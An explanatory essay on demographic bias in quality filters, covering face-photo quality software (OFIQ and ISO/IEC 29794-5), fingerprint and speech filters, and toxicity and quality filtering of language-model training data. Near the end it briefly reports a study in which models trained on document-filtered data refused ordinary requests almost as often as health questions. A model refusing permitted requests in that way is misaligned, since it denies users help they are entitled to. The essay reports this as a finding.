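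The international standard for face image quality is ISO/IEC 29794-5, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025). It defines a unified quality score, which predicts how well matchers will recognise the face, and 27 component measures, each for one property of the image, such as head angle, sharpness or exposure. *Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability of Face Image Quality Measures*, by Busch, Doersch and colleagues, describes the standard's contents. They were members of an ISO working group that studied the measures from July to December 2024.

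OFIQ, the open-source program for scoring face photographs, is the standard's reference implementation. According to *Face Image Quality Measures in OFIQ* (Tams, 2023), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security ran the project and the company secunet wrote the software.

### What the checks prevent

A face matcher can make two kinds of error. A false non-match is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and a false match pairs photographs of two different people. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, a web page from the US standards agency, describes a similar pair of errors for quality software. Rejecting a good image wastes time and money, while accepting a bad one causes recognition errors later. Accepting a bad image matters most when the photograph will serve as a reference for years, as in a passport, which can last ten years and could cause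 trouble on every trip if the picture is bad.

NIST tests how well image-quality software prevents missed matches. Using border photographs, it adjusts 15 accurate face matchers so that they miss 1% of genuine matches, then discards the images with the lowest quality scores and recalculates the error rate. A perfect quality score would eliminate the errors by discarding only the worst 1% of images. Real scores fall short of this, and they do best at finding the least recognisable images.

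Poor images can also cause false matches. Grother (2021), in slides on NIST's evaluations, gives overexposure as an example. But NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes most false matches to similar faces in pristine pictures. The main argument for quality checks is therefore that they reduce false non-matches. At a border gate, these errors usually inconvenience the same person who would be asked for a better picture.

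A request to retake a photograph can help the person in it. Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* quotes the NIST mathematician Joyce Yang on people who have a passport photograph taken at a drugstore and want to be sure that it won't get their application rejected. If software detects blur while they are still at the counter, they can retake the photograph in a minute instead of having to apply again. A retake only helps if the person can fix the problem, which they can do for blur by holding still but can't do if the problem is how the software handles their skin colour.

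### Scores that learn from a matcher

A learned quality score is trained to predict whether a matcher will recognise a face. If the matcher is worse at recognising one group, an accurate score will be lower for that group, however good the photographs are.

One of the methods examined by Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias*, shows how this happens. It labels each training picture with

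*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *s* is the matcher's similarity score for two pictures of the same person, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of its scores for pictures of different people. Suppose that equally clear photographs from groups A and B both have an *s* of 0.7, and that *σ* is 0.1. The matcher is worse at telling people in group B apart, so it gives strangers an average similarity of 0.2 there, compared with 0.1 in group A. The labels are then 6 for A and 5 for B. A quality model trained on these labels will learn to score group B's photographs lower.

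A second method, SER-FIQ, needs no labels. It runs the same picture through the matcher 100 times, switching off random parts of the matcher each time, and compares the 100 lists of numbers that result. If the average distance between the lists is *d*, the quality score is approximately 2/(1 + e^*d*). A distance of 0.1 gives a score of 0.95, and 0.5 gives 0.76. A matcher trained on few Asian faces may produce lists that vary widely for a clear picture of an Asian face, which then gets a low score.

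Terhörst and colleagues tested four face-quality tools with two matchers, both trained on a collection in which more than half the faces were White. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the older matcher, FaceNet, missed 11% of genuine matches for White faces, 34% for Asian faces and 31% for Black faces. The newer matcher, ArcFace, missed 2.6%, 6.6% and 6.4%. As the researchers raised the quality threshold, SER-FIQ, one of the quality tools, removed Asian and Black faces much faster than White ones.

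The label-based method gave Black faces much lower scores when it used the ArcFace matcher, even though 80% of the people in the quality model's training pictures were Black. This is good evidence that the bias came from ArcFace, and that more diverse training pictures for the quality model would not have removed it.

The other two tools did not follow this pattern for ethnicity. A commercial product from Neurotechnology left the ethnic mix almost unchanged, though it gave small children lower scores. FaceQnet, a research model, gave its highest scores to Asian faces, which both matchers recognised poorly. A learned score can therefore reproduce a matcher's bias, but doesn't always. The ethnic comparisons also appear to pool frontal and profile pictures, which the matchers handled very differently, so some of the gaps could arise because the proportion of profile pictures varied between groups.

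Babnik and Štruc (2022), in *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment*, measured how much discarding low-scoring pictures reduces face recognition errors for each group. They used 20,000 pictures of 800 people, balanced by sex and by four racial categories. They removed the lowest-scoring pictures step by step and summarised the remaining errors in an index, where 1 means the removals made no difference and lower is better. With ArcFace as the matcher, the quality method MagFace scored 0.43 for White faces, 0.52 for Asian and Indian faces and 0.56 for Black faces. Differences between men and women were mostly below 10%.

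These figures suggest that a rejection was less likely to prevent an error if the person was Black, Asian or Indian, but they do not show who was rejected more often. General-purpose tools for judging images had smaller racial gaps, but two of the three made recognition worse. Babnik and Štruc found that the better a method worked overall, the more it tended to favour White faces. They concluded that researchers would have to correct the quality score and the matcher together.

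MagFace later became OFIQ's unified score. It trains a matcher to give longer vectors to faces that are easier to recognise, and uses vector length as its quality score. OFIQ's developers chose it because it best predicted the errors of 15 leading matchers. Using that many matchers helps keep the quirks of any one from deciding the result, but a weakness they all share could still affect it.

### Measures that rest on an assumption about faces

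A component measure can treat groups unequally even if it wasn't trained using a matcher. OFIQ's underexposure measure counts the pixels in a face with a brightness of 25 or less, on a scale from 0 to 255. It works only if a correctly lit face has few such pixels.

An invented example shows how a rule that marks down photos for having too many pixels below a brightness of 25 can fail. Suppose the pixels of a dark-skinned face in good light have an average brightness of 60, with a standard deviation of 25. If they follow a bell curve, about 8% of them fall below 25. A light-skinned face in the same light, with an average of 150, has almost none. If the light and the pixel values are then halved, the light-skinned face averages 75 and still has almost no pixels below 25. The rule would mark down the well-lit dark-skinned face and pass the badly lit light-skinned one.

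In *Detection and Mitigation of Bias in Under Exposure Estimation for Face Image Quality Assessment*, Dörsch, Rathgeb and colleagues (2024) tested the measure on 5,311 real, normally exposed photographs. They also trained a neural network to replace it, using synthetic faces, some of them darkened by software.

| Group | Photographs | OFIQ, mean score | OFIQ, lowest score | Replacement, mean score |
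|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 1,105 | 87.4 | 1 | 99.6 |
| Asian | 1,752 | 100 | 97 | 99.9 |
| Caucasian | 1,103 | 99.6 | 7 | 99.4 |
| Indian | 1,351 | 99.8 | 47 | 99.8 |

The replacement nearly closed the gap and was more accurate. At the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common, it was wrong about 7% of the photographs, compared with 11% for OFIQ's measure. Fairness and accuracy improved together because the old rule was wrong about dark skin. With a learned quality score, the two goals can conflict, because copying the matcher's bias makes the score's predictions more accurate.

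The test is limited because the researchers themselves judged the exposure of many of the pictures, and only 35 of the underexposed ones showed people in the African group. The new model clearly accepts well-lit dark faces, but there is much less evidence that it still detects badly lit ones.

Another solution is to avoid measuring skin. Kabbani, Raja and colleagues, in *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment*, measure exposure on the white of the eye, which is much the same colour in everyone. They report that this predicts recognition errors about as well as measuring the whole face. However, allergies and infections can redden the white of the eye, and it covers few pixels in a small photograph.

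#### Open eyes and clear glasses

The eye-openness measure divides the height of the eye opening by the distance from the eyes to the chin. An opening of 9 millimetres gives 0.082 on a face where that distance is 110 millimetres, and 0.075 where it is 120. Two people with equally open eyes can get different results because one has a longer lower face. People with naturally narrow eyes also get lower results, even when their eyes are fully open.

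Clear glasses cause a similar problem. International rules allow them in passport photographs if they don't hide the eyes. The working group ran OFIQ on 85 well-lit, unobstructed portraits, including 25 of people in clear glasses. OFIQ counted the glasses as covering up to 15% of the face, but they had no significant effect on the unified score or the matcher's results.

Busch and colleagues recommend setting the limit on how much of a face can be covered to at least 14.6%, the highest value in their sample. That limit would also allow some photos in which hands or hair cover part of the face, so they think it would be better to retrain the software to ignore clear lenses. They note that older people are more likely to wear glasses, so treating clear lenses as a covering could lead to more rejections for them even if the software handled ageing faces perfectly.

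### Which of the ISO measures vary between groups

In the most reassuring study, *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025), Kabbani, Raja and colleagues ran every measure in the standard, as implemented in OFIQ, on four collections of photographs and compared the scores by age, gender and skin tone. No reliable program for determining skin tone exists, so they labelled 902 people by hand on a ten-point scale and added 19 people whose skin tone was already known.

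Kabbani and colleagues found no clear differences by age or gender for any measure. Only two measures varied considerably by skin tone: luminance mean, which is the average brightness of the face, and dynamic range, which reflects how widely the brightness values are spread. Darker skin received lower scores on both. They acknowledge that the underlying brightness is bound to differ, but argue that the scores should not, because they are supposed to rate the photograph.

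This is evidence against a general bias in the standard, but the study could easily have missed small differences. The researchers compared the shapes of the score distributions by eye and did not set a threshold or count rejections. A strict threshold can turn a barely visible shift into a large gap in rejection rates. The age comparison also covered only people aged 20 to 80.

#### NIST's results by region of birth

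NIST found more differences when it grouped good-quality photographs, of the kind people submit with immigration applications, by sex and by six regions of birth. The working-group report summarises NIST's findings for OFIQ.

| Measure | Groups that differed |
|---|---|
| Underexposure | Higher for people born in East and West Africa |
| Overexposure | Higher for people born in Eastern Europe and East Asia |
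| Eye openness | Slightly lower for West African women and East Asian men |
| Mouth openness | Higher for people born in East Africa |
| Resolution | Slightly lower for people born in Southeast Asia |
| Unified score | Slightly lower for West Africans and for East African women |

According to NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025), quality software should respond to imaging conditions and to behaviour such as turning the head, and should not cause higher rejection rates in one group than in another. The results for OFIQ are distributions of scores, so they do not show how many people in each group would fail at a given threshold. Comparing people by region of birth also does not isolate the effect of skin tone, because the photographers and cameras may have differed between regions too.

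#### A dataset with measured skin tone

A face can look dark in a photograph because of the lighting or because of the person's skin, and the photograph alone often doesn't show which. For *A Skin Tone Annotated Face Image Dataset for Studying Demographic Variability*, Busch, Kibler and colleagues got a reliable reference by measuring volunteers' skin tone directly with a colorimeter held against the forehead, cheeks and hands. They photographed each volunteer in the same studio at five exposure levels, from a quarter of the correct exposure to four times as much.

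The 2026 dataset DAST lets researchers compare a measure's scores for light and dark skin under identical, known lighting. The DAST paper lists five measures that earlier research had linked to skin tone: luminance mean, luminance variance, natural colour, underexposure and overexposure. The list is longer than Kabbani's but leaves out dynamic range.

OFIQ's unified score stayed high even for badly exposed pictures, but its distribution clearly varied between skin-tone classes. This differs from Kabbani's result for the same score but fits NIST's. The evidence is thin because DAST so far contains 80 people, only 19 of them women. The lightest of its ten classes has two women and no men, the second darkest has eight men and no women, and the darkest is empty. A difference between the lightest and second-darkest classes could therefore come from sex as well as skin tone.

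Skin-tone scales also leave out some people, such as those with vitiligo, a disease that causes patches of skin to lose their pigment. In *Towards Inclusive Biometrics*, Dörsch, Laguna Liang and colleagues (2026) created synthetic faces with vitiligo to study its effect on quality scores.

Several of these studies share authors, and Christoph Busch, who helped develop OFIQ, worked on most of them. That makes their criticism of OFIQ more credible, but it also makes their reassuring findings somewhat less independent. OFIQ's developers have responded to the criticism, and *Face Image Quality* (Busch, 2026) lists limited demographic variability as a new criterion for choosing the algorithms in OFIQ 2.

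### A vendor's evaluation

The French company IDEMIA has the opposite interest because it competes with OFIQ. It sells face recognition technology and has entered its own quality software in NIST's tests. IDEMIA's chief AI scientist evaluated OFIQ on the company's private data. *OFIQ Evaluation* (Gentric, 2024) reports much less favourable results than Kabbani's.

Gentric began with eight sets of about 10,000 pictures each, including passport photographs, live pictures from airport and seaport gates, and police mugshots. For each measure, he set the threshold to discard 1% of men's pictures and counted how many women's pictures it discarded. He compared pictures of people with lighter and darker skin in the same way. The unified score and the measure for a neutral expression discarded more of the women's pictures. When set to discard 1% of pictures of lighter-skinned people, measures related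 to lighting discarded more than 20% of pictures of darker-skinned people.

He then ran the unified score on 8 million pictures of 4 million travellers, whose passports recorded their sex. A threshold that discarded 1% of men discarded 2.7% of women, and one that discarded 0.1% of men discarded 0.31% of women. The gap was similar for live pictures and passport photographs. The data included too few people with African passports to test the effect of darker skin.

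A gap in one dataset could come from the software or from the pictures, for example if a gate's camera was positioned for men's average height. Gentric therefore attributes a gap to the software only if it appears in every dataset. This sensibly guards against a quirk of one camera, but it can't rule out a cause that all the datasets share. For example, women may more often have hair across their faces, and photographers in many places may light their subjects with pale skin in mind. The eight datasets also came from only five sources, because each gate supplied both passport and live pictures.

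The test can also miss a real fault in the software. Good lighting in one dataset could hide the gap there, and the test only counts a gap as a fault if it appears in every dataset.

The skin-tone result has a further weakness, because a program estimated skin tone from the pictures themselves. It might label a light-skinned person in a dim picture as darker-skinned, and the same picture might fail the brightness check, which would exaggerate the gap. The case against the luminance and dynamic range measures is still strong, because IDEMIA's finding on them matches that of Kabbani's team, which labelled skin tone by hand and had no commercial reason to find fault with OFIQ.

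The finding on women is less settled. If scores follow bell curves, rejection rates of 2.7% for women and 1% for men imply that women's scores average about 0.4 standard deviations lower. Kabbani's team found that men scored slightly higher than women in two collections, slightly lower in a third and almost the same in the fourth. The software would pass Gentric's test on all four. His sample of travellers is far larger and closer to real use, but outsiders cannot check it.

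### A number for fairness

Researchers often show group differences in plots, which readers can interpret differently. Dörsch, Schlett and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment*, propose several ways of reducing them to a single number. The simplest that they favour starts from the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If there are *n* groups, *Q*ᵢ is the mean quality score of group *i*, and *Q̄* is the average of the group means, then

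*G* = [*n* / (*n* − 1)] × [Σᵢ Σⱼ |*Q*ᵢ − *Q*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*Q̄*)], and fairness = (1 − *G*)³.

A fairness of 1 means all groups have the same mean. The researchers cube 1 − *G* because it stays close to 1 even when one group does clearly worse.

One of their examples has three groups with mean scores of 67, 82 and 89. The differences between pairs are 15, 22 and 7, which add up to 44, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the double sum is 88. The average of the means is 79.3, so the second bracket is 88 / (2 × 9 × 79.3), or 0.062. Multiplying by 3/2 gives a *G* of 0.092. Fairness is (1 − 0.092)³, or about 0.75.

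A fairness score based on means can miss very low scores for individual pictures. If we put the four OFIQ means from the underexposure test into the same formula, we get a fairness score of 0.91. Yet the OFIQ measure gave some normally exposed pictures of African people scores as low as 1. Most of the group's pictures scored well enough to keep the mean high, but a threshold is applied to each picture separately, so it can still reject the low-scoring ones.

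Dörsch and colleagues also propose the mean discard gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest group rejection rates, averaged over all possible thresholds. Suppose the gaps are 1, 5 and 12 percentage points at thresholds of 20, 40 and 60. The average is 6 points, but a kiosk with a threshold of 20 would have a gap of only 1. The working group therefore allows leaving out thresholds that nobody would use.

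Neither number measures whether a rejection was justified. For that, the working-group report points to the incorrect sample discard rate, an ISO measure of how often a system discards samples that the matcher would have handled correctly. An operator can calculate it for each group, along with the rate at which the system keeps samples that later fail to match. Comparing both rates across groups would show whether a higher rejection rate prevented errors or only caused inconvenience. Gentric assumes that mistaken rejections rise and fall with total rejections, but does not measure them separately.

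### Rejections in use

In 2016 New Zealand's online passport service rejected a photograph of Richard Lee, a man of Asian descent, with a message that his eyes were closed, although they were open. This single case shows the kind of mistake an eye-openness check can make, but not how often it happens.

In 2020, the BBC tested the UK's online passport-photo checker on photographs of more than 1,000 politicians from around the world. The checker rated 22% of dark-skinned women's pictures as poor quality, 14% of light-skinned women's, 15% of dark-skinned men's and 9% of light-skinned men's. Dark-skinned women's pictures were therefore rated poor 2.4 times as often as light-skinned men's (the rejection ratio) and passed 0.86 times as often (the retention ratio). Official portraits vary in lighting and style from country to country, so the software may not account for the whole gap. The UK service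 lets applicants submit a picture despite a warning, so these figures don't show what share of people were refused a passport.

From January 2023, the US government required many asylum seekers to use a phone app called CBP One to book an appointment at the Mexican border. Aid groups reported that the app often failed to accept photographs of Black applicants, which could delay or prevent a booking. These reports were based on accounts from people who had sought help and do not include failure rates by race.

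Remote identity checks ask people to photograph themselves and an identity document. The US General Services Administration tested five commercial products on 3,991 people and found that two performed evenly across demographic groups, while another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. These products can reject someone at the document check, the photograph check or the matcher, so the overall rejection rates do not isolate the effect of a quality filter.

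Exam proctoring software uses a webcam to check that the right student is present, and must first detect a face. Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, complained that the software often failed to detect her face unless she shone a lamp on it. In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination and asked her university to disprove it. In 2023 the institute ruled that the university had disproved it, but criticised how the university had handled her complaint. A student can have trouble with such software even when no one can show that skin colour was the cause.

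### Worn fingerprints

A fingerprint matcher compares ridge patterns on fingertips. Skin becomes drier and less elastic with age, and years of manual work can wear the ridges down. Even an accurate scan may then have too little detail to compare.

In 2004, NIST released the first open-source program for scoring fingerprint quality, and Dörsch and colleagues describe its successor, NFIQ 2, as the de facto standard. A low score for an old or worn finger is often correct, unlike a low exposure score for a well-lit dark face. The person needs a better scanner, a different finger or another way to prove who they are, because a fairer formula would not help much. The law behind the EU's Entry/Exit System exempts people who are physically unable to give fingerprints.

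Good comparisons of fingerprint rejection rates by age and occupation are rarer than studies of faces. The ISO working group considered such research desirable but limited its own report to faces.

### Accents and speech filters

Developers of speech datasets often start with recordings that come with a transcript, such as subtitled videos. To remove mismatched pairs, they run speech recognition on each recording and discard it if the result differs too much from the transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the transcript. A high rate can mean that the transcript is wrong, or that it is correct and the software misrecognized words because of the speaker's accent.

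Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and White Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The error rate exceeded 50% in about 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of White speakers.

The study was about transcription and did not filter a dataset. But a developer who used that software to discard every clip with an error rate above 50% would have kept 77% of the Black speakers' clips and 98.4% of the White speakers', a retention ratio of 0.78. The discarded clips would all have had accurate transcripts, because people wrote them. The recognisers date from 2019, and newer ones make fewer errors, so the ratio today could be closer to 1.

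Many pipelines also use a speech detector, which cuts out silence and noise before transcription. It could also cut out quiet or unusual voices, but there is little good evidence on how often this happens to particular accents. A developer could measure this by running the detector on recordings in which people have already marked the speech, and comparing how much speech it misses for each accent.

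## Whether removal does harm, and what could justify it

A filter that rejects one group's items more often than another's has not necessarily wronged anyone. To show that the difference is harmful and unjustified, a critic has to defend four premises:

1. The filter rejects the group's items at a higher rate than other items.
2. The filter's purpose does not explain the difference.
3. The removal leaves the group worse off.
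4. Another method would achieve the purpose about as well with less exclusion.

Courts ask similar questions about a single step in hiring, but the premises also work as a moral argument. The argument fails if any of the first three is false, but if only the fourth is false, the developer still has to weigh what the filter achieves against the harm it does to the group.

### Counting and explaining the gap

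One reason to doubt the first premise is poor labelling, for example by the classifier that researchers use to find African American Language (AAL). Another is that some filters favour groups one might expect them to exclude. Quality classifiers, for instance, kept individuals' websites at a higher rate than organizations'. The premise should therefore specify a filter and a group. Researchers showed that it holds for C4's blocklist and AAL by comparing the same corpus with and without the list. It remains unproven for the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested, because most of the text they used was mislabelled.

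The second premise fails if a group's items contain more of what the filter is meant to catch. Harm filters removed more mentions of women than of men partly because they removed pornography. A critic should therefore compare only items that deserve to pass. Sap and colleagues did this and found that classifiers flagged harmless tweets in AAL far more often than harmless White-aligned tweets.

Quality filters are harder to judge this way, because a developer can define quality as whatever improves the model. By that definition, a filter can rightly remove even a well-written page if it scores low. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether low-scoring pages are useless for training. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. They then trained models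 of several sizes on each version and on the full sample, repeating the text many times.

Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the full sample than on any filtered version. The models were tested on how well they predicted three collections of clean English, which should have favoured the filters. The discarded text therefore contained something useful.

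Filtering still makes sense at today's computing budgets. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on unfiltered text could start to outperform training on text passed through one standard set of filters at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over that pool with a trillion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10²⁷, and the crossover point is about 700 times that. Below that point, a quality filter mainly decides which pages get limited computing time, and a developer who says a page is not good enough means that other pages should come first. The second premise then depends on whether a group's pages are ranked last for a good reason.

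### What a filtered model loses

A model can harm a group by understanding its language poorly, by depicting the group badly or hardly at all, or by serving its members worse, for example with less accurate answers. A defender of filtering can reply that removing one page among billions makes no difference, and that a model can learn the same things from other pages. Researchers can test this reply by training models with and without a filter.

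Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4. They trained others on versions from which they had removed every document with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These versions kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Every model trained for the same number of steps. The researchers then measured each model's loss on text about or by different groups,

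*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens),

where *n* is the number of tokens. A lower loss means better prediction, and e^*L* is the perplexity.

Without the toxicity filter, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for female actors than for male actors, and more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. The increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

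The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in AAL (5.53, a perplexity of about 252) than on White-aligned tweets (4.77, a perplexity of about 118). Filtering widened this gap by raising the loss on AAL tweets more than on White-aligned ones.

This is the most direct evidence that an upstream filter can make a model worse at modeling a group's language. But it comes from a small, old model and thresholds stricter than the 5% cut in Apertus. A higher loss on tweets also does not show that speakers get worse answers.

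Loss can also understate harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts at least a share *ε* of texts, it adds at most −ln(*ε*)/*n* to the loss per token, where *n* is the number of tokens in each text. With texts of 100 tokens and an acceptance rate of 1%, the limit is 0.046. A filter could therefore block almost everything a model writes about a group and barely change the average loss.

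*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 models detoxified after training. With one method, perplexity on harmless tweets rose 2.1-fold for White-aligned English and 4.3-fold for tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method at its strongest setting, the ratio of perplexity on African American Language (AAL) to perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 to almost 400. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in AAL.

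GPT-2 had already learned from the text, so no upstream filter caused these losses. Xu and colleagues attribute them to toxicity labels that associate AAL and identity words with abuse. This fits other evidence about the labels, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, the largest of the older studies. A strict toxicity filter, which kept 61% of C4, reduced average performance on question-answering tests by 2.7% and made models worse at recognising toxic text. Removing the least toxic documents, by contrast, raised average performance by 1.7%. Some of the decline under the strict filter may reflect the smaller amount of text, and the study did not compare social groups.

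A model that is worse at recognising hate speech is a worse moderator for the people targeted by that speech. But none of these experiments measured unequal service, such as worse medical or legal advice for one group, so any claim that an upstream filter caused such inequality is an inference from the filter's effects on prediction.

### Making a model easier to correct

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining to improve its behaviour. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether including toxic text in pretraining makes that behaviour easier to improve. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of C4 text but different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the data. The table shows the average toxicity, scored from 0 to 100, of text the models wrote in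 response to ToxiGen prompts.

| Correction after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a direction that overlaps with other concepts, so steering away from it disturbs those concepts too. With more examples, the direction becomes more distinct. Steered models were least toxic when about 10% of their training data was 4chan posts, and toxicity rose again above that share. Strong steering also raised the loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23 in the model trained with 4chan posts.

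These results weaken the claim that a civil model needs a pretraining corpus free of toxic text, but they do not show that a large model would behave the same way. The scores came from Perspective, which often marks harmless mentions of minorities as toxic, so some of the improvement could come from models mentioning minorities less. Welbl and colleagues found such errors in the scoring of their most strictly filtered model. When that model continued a set of web prompts, 30% of the texts that Perspective rated above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

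Removing knowledge of a subject can have a different effect from removing a tone. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a classifier to find medical content, then removed either whole documents or just the medical tokens, which they replaced with a placeholder. After token removal, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Document removal had a weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computing.

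Both filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but about as well as before on subjects outside biology and medicine. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, so increasing model size did not make up for the missing text.

The researchers then taught the models to refuse health questions. After token removal, a model refused such questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. After document removal, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily distinguish words it has learned from words it has not. Toxic sentences often consist of familiar words, so this distinction would not help a model identify them.

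The study shows that thoroughly removing a subject leaves a model ignorant of it. Although the study did not examine social groups, this finding is relevant to any community whose health information is removed. An ordinary blocklist is much less thorough, and nobody has shown how much of a community's health writing a filter can remove before a model's answers get worse.

### Tracing a later disparity back to a filter

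*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six openly available models on real tweets in AAL. Each model received the start of a tweet and chose between a continuation in AAL and one in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

Across the tweets, Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time after an opening in AAL. Gemma-3 chose AAL 63% of the time, but 43% on a separate set of tweets. All six models gave standard continuations a lower perplexity. The models also judged whether posts were positive, negative or neutral. Even among posts for which a second AAL version had left the answer unchanged, between 13% and 48% of the answers changed with the dialect.

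Filtering out AAL leaves models less of it to learn from, but the six models might treat standard English as the likelier continuation even without filtering. C4 would have contained very little AAL even without its blocklist, so a model trained on either version would probably favour standard English. The six models' developers have not released their full pretraining data, so outsiders cannot compare the text before and after filtering. Later training could also contribute, since *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites evidence of the same preference in reward models, which score answers during that training.

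In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for the source of such gaps at several stages. One possible source was tokenization, which often splits AAL into more pieces than standard English. Yang gave nine models text split into single characters. The accuracy gap between AAL and standard English widened in five models and narrowed in four, so at least part of the cause is in what the models learned.

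Yang also compared how training on different texts would change a model's weights. The changes from an AAL text and its standard English equivalent were less alike than those from two unrelated texts in standard English. Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. The study examined finished models and did not vary their training data, so it does not show how much any filter contributed.

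| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| C4's blocklist removes AAL at a higher rate than other text | Comparison of the corpus with and without the list |
| Strict toxicity filtering widens the gap in predicting AAL | Training experiment |
| Thorough removal of a subject leaves a model ignorant of it | Training experiment, on medicine |
| A wider prediction gap gives AAL speakers worse answers | Inference |
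| Upstream filters cause current models to "correct" AAL | Inference, with several rival explanations |

Researchers could test the last link by training one model on a filtered crawl and another on the same crawl unfiltered, giving both the same later training, and repeating the continuation test.

### What removal achieves

The clearest benefit of removal is a better model for the same amount of computing. When Longpre and colleagues used a quality classifier to remove the lowest-scoring 9% of C4, average question-answering performance rose by 2.5%, with gains of about 6% on biomedical and academic questions. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, the full sample was the worst choice when computing was scarce. This justification is strongest for a university or small company and weakens as the computing budget grows.

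Toxicity filters can also protect the groups whose text they over-remove. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate text that their models wrote in response to tweets. With prompts in AAL, the average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 without the filter to 0.02 with the strictest one. With White-aligned prompts, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Each sample had only 100 texts, but speakers of AAL appear to have benefited at least as much as others. The same filter made the model worse at predicting their language but less likely to answer it with abuse. These effects can't be measured on the same scale, and speakers could reasonably disagree about whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

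Filtering also has a mostly accidental privacy benefit. Longpre and colleagues found a lot of personal information in both highly toxic and low-quality documents, so filters that remove these documents also remove some names and addresses. But books contained the most personal information of any source they examined, and quality classifiers tend to score books highly.

Some people do not want a company to train on their writing. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people's online writing enters training data "without consent or even awareness". For someone who objects, removal is a gain, which is a serious objection to the third premise. In a retention ratio, deleting an unwilling person's diary counts as a loss to the group.

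Yet quality and toxicity filters do not depend on authors' wishes, so they can delete a blog whose owner would have been happy to contribute and keep one whose owner objects. A filter that removed more of one group's writing would give that group more privacy, but its members would not have chosen it.

Individual and group interests can also conflict. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users wanted to decide when a model uses AAL. They have that choice only if the model can write AAL, which it must learn from the writing of people who may not want it used. Asking contributors for permission would respect both interests, though it would yield far less text.

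### Epistemic injustice

Stranisci and colleagues call the removal of text that mentions marginalised groups "epistemic erasure", and their title refers to epistemic injustice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" in a 2007 book of the same name for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice makes a listener believe someone too little, as when police doubt a man's word because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts that a group needs to make sense of its experience. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before it had a name.

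Filtering out a web page does not fit testimonial injustice well, because the filter does not judge whether the author is telling the truth and the page stays online for others to read. Fricker also requires prejudice, so an innocent error, such as removing a catalogue under a rule about repeated lines, does not qualify. A classifier trained on prejudiced labels comes closer, although some annotators may have misjudged AAL out of ignorance rather than prejudice.

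Fricker also describes a pre-emptive form of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice keeps people from asking a group's members for information. This fits filtering better, because a filter determines whose writing a model can learn from before any user asks a question. Whether a deletion silences someone in this way depends on who wrote the text. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the tools flagged a sentence that describes a drag queen character as a likely stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. Nothing in the sentence shows that its author is queer, so deleting it reduces the depiction of a group without necessarily silencing a member. The annotators wanted to keep 16 other sentences because they contained first-person testimony, and those are stronger candidates for this kind of silencing.

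Hermeneutical injustice would require a pattern of removals. Suppose filters deleted most of what gay men write about their health, and people came to rely on chatbots for such information. Concepts the community had developed could then be missing from the sources everyone consults. Nobody has shown this effect for a social group.

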